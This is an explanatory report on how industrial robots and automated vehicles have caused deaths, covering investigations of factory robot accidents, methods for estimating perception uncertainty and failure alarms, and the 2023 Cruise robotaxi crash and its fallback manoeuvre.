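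## What investigations of industrial robot deaths found

Official investigations of deaths caused by factory robots mostly describe machines that had no way to detect people, although the best-known death was first reported as a robot mistaking a worker for an object. Better recognition could help a robot that makes that mistake, but not one that doesn't try to detect people at all.

### The death at the Goseong pepper plant

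On the evening of 7 November 2023, a robot that lifted boxes of bell peppers onto pallets crushed a man in his forties at an export packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a company that installs industrial robots and had come to check whether this one's sensor was working. The robot's arm pressed his head and chest against the conveyor belt, and he died of his injuries.

The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* repeated a Yonhap news agency report that the machine appeared to have malfunctioned and "identified the man as a box". Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* also attributed this explanation to the police.

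On 9 November, the police described the accident differently. Kim's Associated Press report, *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, gives the fullest account. The head of investigations at the Goseong police station said that the machine "simply picks up boxes and puts them on pallets" and was not an advanced robot with artificial intelligence. A second, anonymous officer said that security video showed the man moving near the robot with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the robot. The officer called it "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". The police thought human error more likely than a problem with the machine but were still checking it for defects.

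The two explanations are similar in that neither involves software that compared "person" with "box" and chose the wrong one. A simple box sensor may register only that something is in the pick-up position. If the man's body triggered it, "identified the man as a box" is a loose description, because any object would have produced the same signal. If the box in his hands triggered it, the sensor was right, because a box was there. The explanation involving the box in his hands has better support because it draws on video, but it comes from one anonymous officer two days after the death.

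"Human error" also leaves a lot unexplained. The man was testing a sensor, which is hard to do with the power off. Industrial robots usually have a manual mode for such work, which limits the arm to 250 millimetres per second and stops it when the person lets go of a switch. The news reports don't mention whether the robot was in that mode or whether there was a fence around it. The police do not appear to have published a final finding, so the cause is still uncertain.

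### Four deaths that US officials investigated

American records are more detailed. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, runs a programme with several states that investigates deaths at work to prevent similar ones. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts enforce workplace safety law. The table compares four of the deaths they investigated.

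| Place | Task | Guarding | Power | What set the machine moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebraska, 1999 | Watching a mechanic repair a conveyor | No barrier around the robotic platform | Off for one conveyor, on for the platform | A foot broke a light beam |
| Washington State, 2015 | Removing plastic from a driverless forklift | Sensors on the vehicle that did not cover the space under its forks | On, with no emergency stop | The plastic left the sensors' field |
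| Alabama, 2016 | Clearing a sensor fault | An enclosed robot cell, with workers inside | On | Unclear from the official statements |
| Michigan | Troubleshooting a welding line | Interlocked gates, with a way between cells that avoided them | On in the neighbouring cells | The next cell's robot delivered a part |

The Nebraska death is the closest parallel to Goseong. According to the Nebraska Department of Labor's *Machine Operator Crushed by Robotic Platform* (1999), boxes at a meat-packing plant travelled along a conveyor until they broke a light beam, and a 300-pound platform then moved to collect them. A 23-year-old worker stepped onto the conveyor, apparently to better see a repair to another just above it. His foot broke the beam, and the platform came down 10 to 15 feet and struck his head.

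The mechanic had shut off the conveyor he was repairing, but not the platform, whose power switch was on the floor below. The investigators concluded that locking out the whole system, as the company's own rules required, could have prevented the death. The company had trained him in lockout and had enforced its policy of dismissing workers who broke the procedure. It later put a protective grate around the platform, which works even if someone forgets the second switch.

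In a death in Washington State, the forklift's sensors worked as designed. The state FACE Program's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* describes driverless forklifts that stopped and sounded an alarm when anything entered their detection field. Strips of torn plastic wrap often set them off. Investigators believe a 45-year-old worker reached under a forklift's raised forks to remove one of these strips while his body was outside the field. Removing the plastic cleared the field, so the forklift resumed its task and lowered its forks onto him.

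The forklift probably read the field correctly both times, first when it detected an obstacle and then when it detected none. The danger came from a rule that let the forklift resume as soon as the field was clear, even though the field didn't cover everywhere a person could be. The manufacturer's manual required workers to press the emergency stop first, which would have kept the forklift still until somebody reset it. The investigators recommended adding that requirement to the company's written procedures and training. Their account rests on preliminary data, and nobody saw the forks come down.

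The Alabama case shows why people skip such steps. Regina Elsea, aged 20, and three co-workers entered a robot cell at the car-parts maker Ajin to clear a sensor fault, and a robot started up and struck her. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case* says that in the previous 15 minutes, workers had entered cells at least five times in front of their supervisors without locking out the power. If each lockout and restart had taken three minutes, five would have taken the full 15 minutes. Ajin pleaded guilty to a wilful safety violation and had to pay a $500,000 fine and $1 million to Elsea's estate. In the U.S. Department of Labor's *Administrative law judge affirms citations; Alabama automotive parts supplier to pay $1.3M* (2023), an OSHA official blamed "shortcuts to minimize downtime and maintain production".

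Michigan State University's *Case 404* describes the death of a 57-year-old technician on a line of three cells in Michigan. She went in through the safety gate of Cell 3, then apparently stepped over a lowered inner door into Cell 2, whose own gate stayed shut. The robot from Cell 1 brought in the next part and crushed her head against the fixture. The line's programming was supposed to prevent the robots from Cells 1 and 3 from being in Cell 2 at the same time, but both were there. The state regulator cited the employer because workers entered the line for minor adjustments without locking it out.

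### When a colleague restarts the robot

Some robots stop correctly when a person enters, but a co-worker then restarts them while the person is still inside. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*, an account on a safety engineering website, describes a death in December 2024. Sensors at the entrance stopped the robot when an 18-year-old walked in to clean a sensor. A co-worker who didn't know he was there then reset the machine from the control panel.

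A very similar accident happened in September 2026, again in Goseong. Two workers at a food factory entered the area around a palletising robot to check a fault. One came out, thought the other had too, and pressed the reset button, according to a company disclosure in NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026). The robot crushed the man who was still inside, and he died four days later. In *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황*, 최 (2026) reported for the broadcaster KNN that the labour ministry had found that nobody had locked and tagged the power switch, and that the victim normally drove a forklift. The police and the ministry were still investigating at the end of September.

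The perception error in these two deaths was human. The colleague believed the cell was empty, and the robot had no way to check.

### How many deaths, and during what work

The best American count is in Layne's *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023). Layne, a NIOSH researcher, searched the short descriptions in a national census of deaths at work for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each match. Layne found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them (78%), a robot moving under its own power struck the worker.

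At least 24 of the 41 deaths (59%) happened during maintenance. The descriptions specify the kind of maintenance in 17 cases, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Layne gives no separate figure for setup. Maintenance deaths rose from 8 of 19 in 1992–2004 to 16 of 22 in 2005–2017, but that may be because the later descriptions were longer and more detailed.

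A high share of deaths during maintenance doesn't prove that an hour of maintenance is more dangerous than an hour of ordinary work beside a robot with no fence. Most of these robots were fixed in place, and many such machines work behind fences that people cross mainly to repair or adjust something. The fences may be preventing deaths during normal production, which would raise that share. To separate this effect from the danger of maintenance itself, researchers would need to know how many hours people spend inside the fences.

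The total is uncertain too. Layne believes the search missed some deaths, and NIOSH had earlier counted 61 for the shorter period from 1992 to 2015. The counts may differ largely because they used different definitions of a robot. Layne says there is no clear one. In *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types*, Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues add that injury records lack standard codes for robots and seldom explain how an accident happened.

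Newer figures are less complete. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" list nine deaths between January 2019 and February 2024. One was from natural causes, and only three of the entry titles clearly name a robot as the machine that crushed the worker. In South Korea, Asia Business Daily reports 355 casualties from industrial robots between 2011 and 2020, including 29 deaths. Just over half of the casualties were caught in the machine, and about a third were involved in collisions.

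Nonfatal injuries may differ from fatal ones. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims, and the yearly number fell by 51% over the period. About three-quarters involved robot arms in a workspace shared with people. Most injuries were minor, with 85% of claims leading to no more than seven days off work, and about a fifth came from overexertion, such as straining to lift robot parts. The researchers also cite *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, a study of 77 severe injuries reported to OSHA between 2015 and 2022, which calls for guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual limbs. Better perception could therefore prevent some injuries, particularly to hands.

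### A signal that stands for something else

The control logic in most of these cases was probably close to this, where ∧ means "and":

$$\text{move} \;=\; \text{power on}\;\wedge\;\text{start condition met}\;\wedge\;\text{no stop signal}$$

The start condition was a broken light beam in Nebraska, a clear detection field in Washington State, and a press of the reset button in the 2024 and 2026 deaths. Each condition was usually met when it was safe for the machine to move. A broken beam normally meant that a box had arrived, and a reset normally meant that everyone was out. When the condition was met but moving was unsafe, the machine still made its normal movement at normal force, because nothing in its logic depended on whether a person was there. Cutting the power keeps the machine still whatever its sensors register.

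This resembles a planner that receives only the label "box". In both cases, the machine acts on a single signal as if it were certain, though the actual situation is more complicated. The Washington worker also changed the sensor reading by removing the plastic, which allowed the forklift to move, much as a robot in closed loop changes its own sensor readings by acting.

But these machines could not misclassify an object, because they had no classifier and produced no probabilities. The light beam really was interrupted, and more training images or better calibration would not have changed the signal. In Tempe, by contrast, Uber's software could have labelled Herzberg a pedestrian but never did.

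Failures of simple logic are also easier to foresee. An engineer who reads the Nebraska plant's control program can see that anything breaking the beam will bring the platform down, and can test this with a broom handle. Engineers have no comparably simple test for a learned classifier.

### Which view the deaths support

These deaths mostly support protecting people by means that don't depend on recognizing what is in the cell. A lock on the right power switch would probably have prevented all four American deaths in the table, and a lock that only the absent worker could open would have stopped the restarts in 2024 and 2026.

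They also expose a weakness in that view, since people can go around the protection. HSA's *Kildare company fined €75,000 after worker was struck and killed* (2025) describes a death in Ireland in which the worker entered a danger zone through a gate that had been added later and bypassed the built-in safeguards. CDC's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* records that after a robot pinned a die-cast operator in 1984, the employer had to fence off gaps in the existing barrier. Lockout is especially easy to neglect because it takes time on every entry, and a worker who skips it may go years without being hurt.

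A camera that blocks a restart when it detects a person could be a useful second layer of protection. If workers skip lockout on one entry in ten and the camera misses one person in 50, one entry in 500 has no protection, assuming the two failures are independent. Even if everybody stopped locking out and relied on the camera, only one entry in 50 would be unprotected, compared with one in ten without it. But people clearing a jam often crouch behind machinery, where the camera may miss more of them. If it missed one in five and everybody relied on it, twice as many entries would be unprotected as without the camera.

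The investigations also give some support to critics of excessive caution. Stray plastic kept stopping the forklifts in Washington State, and the workers in Alabama kept going into the cells to deal with faults. When a robot stops for something harmless and a person has to reach into the machine to clear the stop, the false alarm creates a new chance of an accident, even though stopping may seem the safer choice. Designers can reduce this danger by letting workers clear common faults from outside the fence.

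The deaths provide almost no evidence for or against widening margins under uncertainty, or weighing possibilities by their probability and consequences. As far as the investigations show, none of these machines estimated the probability that a person was present, so there was no estimate for a planner to use. Layne writes that most of the 41 deaths appeared to involve traditional industrial robots, and only seven involved mobile ones. Robots that rely on learned perception were rare in workplaces for most of that period, so they could hardly have caused many of the deaths, however often they made mistakes.

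A few misclassifications by robots could also have gone unnoticed. Layne's categories covered the type of robot, its movement and any maintenance, but not what its sensors had registered, and the descriptions of 11 of the 41 deaths don't give the type of robot. To tell a recognition error from a robot that wasn't sensing its surroundings at all, investigators need a recording of the robot's sensor data and software output, like the one the NTSB had from Uber's car.

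## Whether a robot can tell when its perception is wrong

The machines in most of those investigations did not estimate whether a person was present. Robots with learned perception usually do, and wider margins, expected-loss calculations and second looks all rely on that estimate. But being more cautious when uncertain can prevent an accident only if the robot is highly uncertain when it is mistaken.

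Suppose the delivery robot passes 10,000 low shapes in a year, mislabels 100 of them, and slows down for the 500 with the highest uncertainty. If the uncertainty is unrelated to whether the label is wrong, the robot will slow down for about five of its 100 mistakes. If all the mistakes are among the 500 most uncertain shapes, it will slow down for all 100 mistakes, with the same total delay. Real uncertainty estimates mostly fall between these two cases, and each estimation method misses particular kinds of mistake.

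### Ways to estimate uncertainty

The cheapest estimate comes from the classifier's own output. A classifier calculates a raw score $z_k$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a classifier's raw scores are 6 for a box and 2 for a child, softmax converts them to 98% box. Softmax divides 100% among the listed classes, so it can't show that none of them fits. A child in a cardboard costume may look little like anything in the training images, but the output is still 98% box if the raw score for "box" is four points higher than the score for "child".

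Engineers can correct general overconfidence by dividing the raw scores by a constant chosen on new data. Dividing by 2 reduces the 98% to 88%. But dividing never changes which class ranks first, and it lowers confidence in correct labels as well as wrong ones.

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks and compare their predictions. Suppose five networks each give the brown shape a 30% chance of being a child. Their agreement suggests that the image is unclear. If they give 2%, 5%, 5%, 48% and 90%, the average is still 30%, but the disagreement suggests that the shape is unlike the training images. This method fails when the networks make the same mistake, as in Bakshi and Bose's planning experiments. Five networks trained on the same images may all label the costumed child as a box with 99% confidence.

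Measuring disagreement doesn't require training several networks. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) make small random changes to the weights of a single network and compare the movements the altered copies produce for a robot. In simulation, this detected failures better than sampling several movements from the unaltered network, which mainly shows how varied that network's movements are.

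Software can also measure how unfamiliar an input is. A network turns each image into a list of internal values *f*. Engineers record the average μ of these lists over the training data, and a matrix Σ that describes how the values vary together. The distance of a new image from the training data is then

$$D^2=(f-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)$$

With only one value, this distance is the square of the number of standard deviations from the average. A large distance may indicate a costume, a strange camera angle or fog, but also a box in an unusual colour that the robot would have labelled correctly. And the distance can be small when the robot is wrong, because a crouching person in a grey coat may resemble hundreds of boxes in the training set.

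The last common sign of a perception error is inconsistency. Labels may change from one image to the next, as they did before the Tempe crash, or the camera may detect a child where the lidar measures a flat poster. A disagreement between sensors shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. Consistency is weaker evidence that the robot's perception is right, because the wrong labels in the Lyft recordings were often consistent, and fog can hide a person from a camera and a lidar at the same time.

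### Better and worse uncertainty in simulated driving

Shah and colleagues measured how much the quality of uncertainty estimates matters by connecting one planner to three predictors. Two of them, HAICU and Trajectron++, share the same basic network, which forecasts several possible paths for each nearby road user and puts an ellipse of uncertainty around each future position. Trajectron++ takes only positions and movements as inputs, while HAICU also takes the full list of class probabilities. Both learned from recorded drives that included class probabilities. The third predictor, which was much simpler, assumed that everything would keep its current velocity, with the same small uncertainty at every future moment.

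The planner then drove in nuPlan, a benchmark that starts simulated scenes from recorded drives and lets the other road users react. In the table, progress is relative to the human driver's, and time to collision assumes that everyone keeps their current velocity. The overall score is nuPlan's own, and the figures after ± are standard errors.

| Predictor | Looks ahead | Progress | Time to collision | Overall score |
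|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAICU | 3 s | 0.73 | 1.44 s | 0.72 ± 0.05 |
| Trajectron++ | 3 s | 0.85 | 0.89 s | 0.64 ± 0.04 |
| Constant velocity | 3 s | 0.78 | 0.71 s | 0.70 ± 0.04 |
| HAICU | 8 s | 0.68 | 2.52 s | 0.79 ± 0.04 |
| Trajectron++ | 8 s | 0.43 | 1.19 s | 0.55 ± 0.06 |
| Constant velocity | 8 s | 0.77 | 1.69 s | 0.72 ± 0.04 |

The gap between 0.79 and 0.55 is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its cause is less clear, because the nuPlan data contain no class probabilities and HAICU therefore ran without the input that distinguishes it. At most, the result shows that a predictor trained with class probabilities produces more useful forecasts even when they are missing. It doesn't show that passing them to the predictor makes a car drive better.

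Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to better uncertainty, and some evidence supports this. At eight seconds, HAICU's best guesses were less accurate than those of Trajectron++, with an average error of 5.70 metres against 4.71 for the best of five forecasts. HAICU, however, typically gave the paths that road users actually took nearly four times the probability density that Trajectron++ did, and its uncertainty ellipses had less than a sixth of the area. But the standard measure of calibration error was 0.13 for both.

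The result with the constant-velocity predictor also fits that explanation poorly. The predictor gave its position errors a standard deviation of only 14 centimetres in each direction, even eight seconds ahead. This was badly overconfident by the measure on which HAICU did well, yet the planner scored 0.72 with it, well above its score with Trajectron++. Shah and colleagues suggest that many road users in nuPlan move at a nearly constant velocity, so a planner may have little need for good uncertainty estimates there.

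They also multiplied the covariance of every forecast by a fixed factor before the planner received the forecast. The covariance sets the size of the ellipses, so shrinking it to a third narrows each ellipse to about 58% of its original width.

| Covariance multiplied by | HAICU score | HAICU time to collision | Trajectron++ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.76 | 2.27 s | 0.58 |
| 1/3 | 0.77 | 2.35 s | 0.58 |
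| 1/2 | 0.71 | 2.27 s | 0.58 |
| 1 (unscaled) | 0.73 | 3.19 s | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.83 s | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 1.83 s | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 2.37 s | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 2.04 s | 0.47 |

The table shows no sign that the car became steadily safer as its stated uncertainty increased. With HAICU, time to collision was longest without scaling and shorter at every larger setting. One possible reason is that large ellipses overlap and leave the planner few acceptable paths, much as in the freezing robot problem. The standard errors are between 0.7 and 0.9 seconds, however, so the differences between settings may be mostly noise.

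Shah and colleagues conclude from the 0.77 that HAICU's forecasts are too cautious. This is weak evidence, because the difference of 0.04 is smaller than its standard error of 0.05. They also don't explain why the unscaled HAICU score is 0.73 here but 0.79 in the main comparison, a gap larger than the improvement from shrinking.

In the Trajectron++ column, cutting the ellipses to a quarter of their area barely raised the score, so their size alone can't explain why Trajectron++ did so much worse. Shah and colleagues give an example in which Trajectron++ missed the possibility that a following car would turn right, so the planner kept clear of the wrong places. A larger ellipse does little to protect anyone if it surrounds a path the other car won't take.

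### Failure alarms for robots without labels

Vision-language-action models are networks that turn camera images and written instructions directly into robot movements, so there may be no class probability to inspect. Researchers have instead looked for signs that the robot is about to fail at its task. The tasks are mostly picking up, moving and stacking objects, where failure usually means a dropped bowl rather than an injury, but the problem of recognising a mistake in time is similar.

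Some of these models choose each movement from a list of options and assign each option a probability. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, averaged the probabilities of the chosen options and checked whether this average matched the success rate in simulation. For the model they followed most closely, calibration improved until about halfway through a task, then levelled off or got worse. Late in a task, the next movement may be obvious even after a mistake that the robot can't undo, so confidence can stay high when the attempt has already failed.

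Rewording each instruction in 20 ways ("grab the mug" for "pick up the coffee cup") and averaging the model's confidence across the versions cut calibration error by up to about 40% for one model but helped others much less. Newer methods learn from results more directly. *CalVLA* (2026) trains the model's own confidence on whether its attempts succeeded, while *VLAConf* (2026) calculates how familiar a situation is and converts that into a probability of success in a separate step.

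Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, combined two of the signals described above and tested them on real robot arms. One alarm goes off when the network's internal values are far from those in the training data. The network plans several movements, and the robot carries out the first few before the network plans again. The second alarm goes off if the new plan keeps conflicting with the unused part of the old one. The researchers recorded about 80 attempts at each of six tasks with each of two models, X-VLA and π0.5. The table gives results for six of the twelve combinations of task and model.

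| Task and model | Failures caught by unfamiliarity | Caught by inconsistent plans | Caught by either | False alarms in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, X-VLA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 14% |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 96% | 40% | 96% | 7% |
| Kitchen, π0.5 | 1% | 89% | 89% | 12% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 61% | 50% | 69% | 33% |
| Blocks, X-VLA | 7% | 47% | 52% | 0% |
| Mixer, π0.5 | 24% | 17% | 33% | 0% |

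Across all twelve, the combined alarm caught between 33% and 100% of failures, with false alarms in 0% to 33% of successful attempts. On the kitchen task, the unfamiliarity alarm caught every failure with one model and almost none with the other, so a good result on one robot is weak evidence that the alarm will work on another. Some of the variation arises because each threshold was set from only 20 successful attempts, so a single unusual attempt can raise it a lot. Seligmann and colleagues also describe failures that neither signal detects, such as a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, and they warn against relying on the alarm alone around people.

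### Unfamiliar tasks, false alarms and warning time

Failure alarms tend to become less reliable when conditions change, which is when a robot most needs them. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict failures from a robot model's internal values, using only the part of each failed attempt before the mistake. They set the alarm threshold with a conformal method meant to limit false alarms to 20% of successful attempts. The false alarm rate averaged 19% on simulated tasks like those in the training data, but 37% on new tasks. The share of failures caught in time also fell, from 73% to 62%.

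Their own method sets a threshold only if the data support both a limit on false alarms and a minimum rate of timely detection. With the same 20% limit, it found one in only 7 of 14 tests. In those seven, false alarms rose from an average of 10% on familiar tasks to 16% on new ones, and timely detection fell from 58% to 37%. In the other seven tests, it gave no threshold, so engineers would at least know before using the robot that they can't have the guarantee they asked for.

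The results on a real arm were weaker. Podolinsky and colleagues' main score averages timely detection over false alarm rates from 0% to 40%. A perfect detector would score 100, and one that guessed at random at the start of each attempt would score about 20. Their detector scored 48 on familiar tasks but only 26 on an unfamiliar one, about the same as the best alternative.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare an alarm for such changes by adding clutter, new objects and reworded instructions to its training and calibration data. They scored the alarm on a measure that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are right. On a real robot arm, the added data raised the score from 0.41 to 0.54 with one model and from 0.75 to 0.81 with another. But most attempts failed in these tests, so an alarm that went off every time would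 have scored 0.73 with the first model and 0.77 with the second. The improved alarm did worse than that with the first model, though its score was averaged over nine thresholds, some of them extreme.

Frequent failure in the laboratory also makes alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in service. If π is the share of attempts that fail, the chance that an alarm is right is

$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi\,d}{\pi\,d+(1-\pi)\,a}$$

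where *d* is the share of failures that the alarm catches and *a* the share of successful attempts in which it goes off. About 58% of attempts failed in Podolinsky and colleagues' simulations. With *d* = 58% and *a* = 10%, as on their familiar tasks, about 89% of alarms would be right. If the same robot failed in only 1% of attempts, about 5% would be. Pausing for another look may be worth it at that rate, but a robot that called a supervisor every time would waste 19 calls out of 20.

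The studies give less information about how much warning a person or a planner would have. *FailureSpot* (2026) reports alarms before the average time of failure, but some may have come after the failure in their own attempt. Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm as early even if it comes only at the moment the mistake becomes apparent. On their real arm, the most common failure was a bad grasp, which became apparent 4.7 seconds into the attempt on average. An alarm could therefore have given at most 4.7 seconds of warning on average, and much less if detecting the problem required a few seconds of movement.

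The moment of failure is also partly a matter of judgement. *SAFE* (2025) had people mark when somebody should take over from the robot, and its alarms also came before the marked time. When a robot got stuck, the marked time was often a few seconds after it stopped making progress. An alarm can therefore count as early even though the trouble has already begun.

### Correcting perception while the robot is moving

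An alarm leaves the robot to decide what to do next. Miao and colleagues instead change the estimate before the controller receives it. Their system keeps a simulated car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, using a camera. It works in four steps:

1. Before the test, drive in many kinds of weather and record both the true situation and what the perception system reported, about 5,000 pairs in all.
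2. Train a second network on these pairs to work backwards from a report to the situations that could have produced it.
3. While driving, use this network to generate a set of possible situations from each new report.
4. Choose the riskiest situation in the set that the car can still handle safely, and act as if it were the true one.

If the camera estimates that the car ahead is 20 metres away, but similar estimates have sometimes been made when the car was only 15 metres away, the controller brakes as if the distance were 15 metres. The method resembles Dean and colleagues' rule that a command must be safe in every possible state, but it learns the possible states from past errors instead of assuming a maximum error. It can help even when perception is confidently wrong, as long as the second network has learned from similar mistakes.

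The researchers tested 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect perception the car was safe in all of them, but with the camera it was safe only in the nine with clear weather. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and lengthened those trips by an average of 2.8%. In the remaining 12, the true situation was missing from the set at some point.

In a separate check, the set contained the true situation 91% of the time, which is low for a system that relies on every reading. If the misses were independent, the chance of ten readings in a row without a miss would be about 40%. A miss doesn't always cause a crash, however, and the choice of controller made a large difference. Each controller faced 15 foggy and rainy combinations. After the correction, one was safe in all 15 and another in only six.

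On the same road with the same controller, the correction delayed the car almost as much in clear air as in the heaviest fog and rain. It therefore worked more like a well-chosen fixed margin than like caution that varies with uncertainty.

### Matching the remedy to the error

If the uncertainty is high and the planner receives it, the robot can slow down, widen its margin, take another reading from a different position or call a supervisor. Better detection would add little here. The main task is to choose a response that is not too disruptive given the number of false alarms. In an example from Zollo and Zemel, a robot has to put a wine bottle on a rack. It keeps moving while its confidence is low, since a closer look may raise it, and stops only if confidence is still low when the gripper is about to touch something. In one simulated attempt this would have stopped the robot before it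 knocked the bottle over, but in another it would have interrupted a successful grasp.

Sometimes there are clear signs of uncertainty, but no part of the robot acts on them. This happened with the changing labels in Tempe, and it can happen whenever a planner receives only the most likely class. Engineers then need to make the robot use the signal, for example by passing every class probability to the planner, keeping an object's history when its label changes, or limiting speed while the labels keep changing. This is probably the cheapest kind of improvement, because it requires no new sensor and little new data. But engineers should first check that the signal is informative. In the Lyft recordings, label switching was a better warning than the class probabilities, which stayed high while the labels switched.

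A rule that responds to uncertainty can't help a robot that is confidently wrong, such as one that gives a costumed child a 99.9% chance of being a box. A Cruise robotaxi made a comparable mistake in 2023, when its software labelled a collision with a pedestrian as a side impact and acted on that label. Protection against such mistakes has to work even when the robot shows no uncertainty. Margins based on past errors do this to some extent, because they count confident mistakes as well as hesitant ones. Miao and colleagues' correction also helps to some extent, but both methods depend on the next mistake resembling earlier ones.

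For mistakes that nobody has recorded, the robot needs low speed, low force or a separate brake that reacts to any solid object. Another sensor, such as a thermal camera, can also give the robot a reason to slow down by disagreeing with a reading that is confident but wrong.

Engineers can find out which of these problems they have by checking how uncertain the software was just before each of a robot's recorded mistakes, and whether the planner responded. If the uncertainty was low before most of the mistakes, lowering the alarm threshold will mainly produce more false alarms.

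## Whether there is a safe action to fall back on

A robot that detects that its perception may be wrong still has to do something. Advice to "act conservatively" assumes that at least one action is known to be safe. A sidewalk robot that is unsure what is in front of it can usually stop safely, but a car in traffic may have no safe action. The car also has to rely on the perception system that is in doubt to choose between stopping, pulling over and driving on. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi dragged an injured woman along the road while carrying out a manoeuvre its designers had included for safety.

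### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in the city. At about 9:29 pm, an empty one was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, but oncoming traffic stopped her in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

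In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the sequence of events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event | Cruise car's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | Pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 |
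| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 |
| −2.0 | The software loses continuous track of her | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The software sends braking and steering commands | 19.1 |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 |
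| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a mode that slows the car to a stop | |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet farther on | 0 |

The pullover was the response Cruise had designed for many collisions. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose between pulling over and staying put based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. On 2 October it labelled a frontal impact as a side impact and chose to pull over. At the time, the car's body was blocking much of the lidar's view of the woman. There was also an error in the map. Cruise later explained that the software failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane, so it did not need to move over.

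The choice of fallback therefore depended on perception when it was least reliable. The car also started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, too soon for new sensor readings or a person to correct the mistake. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, while the car was still dragging the pedestrian. They could tell from the slightly delayed video that the car had hit her.

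Two simpler signals, neither of which required the software to recognise a person, limited the harm. The software braked because something was in the space ahead, even though it was no longer reliably tracking a pedestrian. Later, the slipping wheel ended a pullover that might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

### Accurate tracking, but an avoidable impact

Exponent found that the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan before they collided. Koopman doesn't dispute this but argues that the software made poor use of the information. The car gained 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds she was in its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. She was gone by then, but California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down, and the extra speed left less time to react to a surprise.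 The software also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but did not account for that possibility.

Exponent's finding covers only the period before the Nissan hit her. The software lost continuous track of her about 0.9 seconds after that collision, although she had to be nearby.

Koopman reports that, by Exponent's calculation, the Cruise car would have avoided contact completely if it had braked when the pedestrian entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, although Cruise wrote that the car "unavoidably struck her". The published speed and distance support Exponent's calculation. To stop from 18.4 mph in 21.5 feet, a car has to brake at 0.53 g, or at about 0.7 g if the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. A car can usually brake that hard on a dry road. But the software took about half a second to send a braking command, and in that time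 the car covered about two-thirds of the distance.

"Unavoidable" is more accurate for a human driver, who would rarely react within 0.78 seconds. But an attentive driver might have braked on seeing the Nissan hit her, more than two seconds earlier.

There is reason to read the reports with some caution. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that Cruise published Exponent's analysis with heavy redactions. Smith also objects to summing up the crash as a driverless car dragging a pedestrian, because that leaves out the driver who hit her first. Koopman recommends assuming that the reports show Cruise in the best possible light. If so, the finding that the car could have stopped is especially credible, because it counts against Cruise, which paid for the reports.

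### Why a "minimal risk condition" may not minimise risk

The Cruise car's software began the pullover to reach a minimal risk condition, the stopped state in which an automated vehicle's fallback ends. The car ended up stable and stopped, but with one of its tyres on the woman's leg. Despite its name, a minimal risk condition need not be the least risky option. Koopman points out that SAE J3016, the industry document that defines the term, requires only a stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, and that it explicitly excludes safety from its scope.

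A vehicle's least risky option may still be unsafe, because its risk may be higher than people are willing to accept. Suppose a car with failing sensors is in a tunnel with no shoulder. Stopping has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious crash, and driving on has a 1 in 500 chance. Stopping minimises the risk, but few regulators would call it safe. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, make the same distinction between the least risk in the current situation and a safe state.

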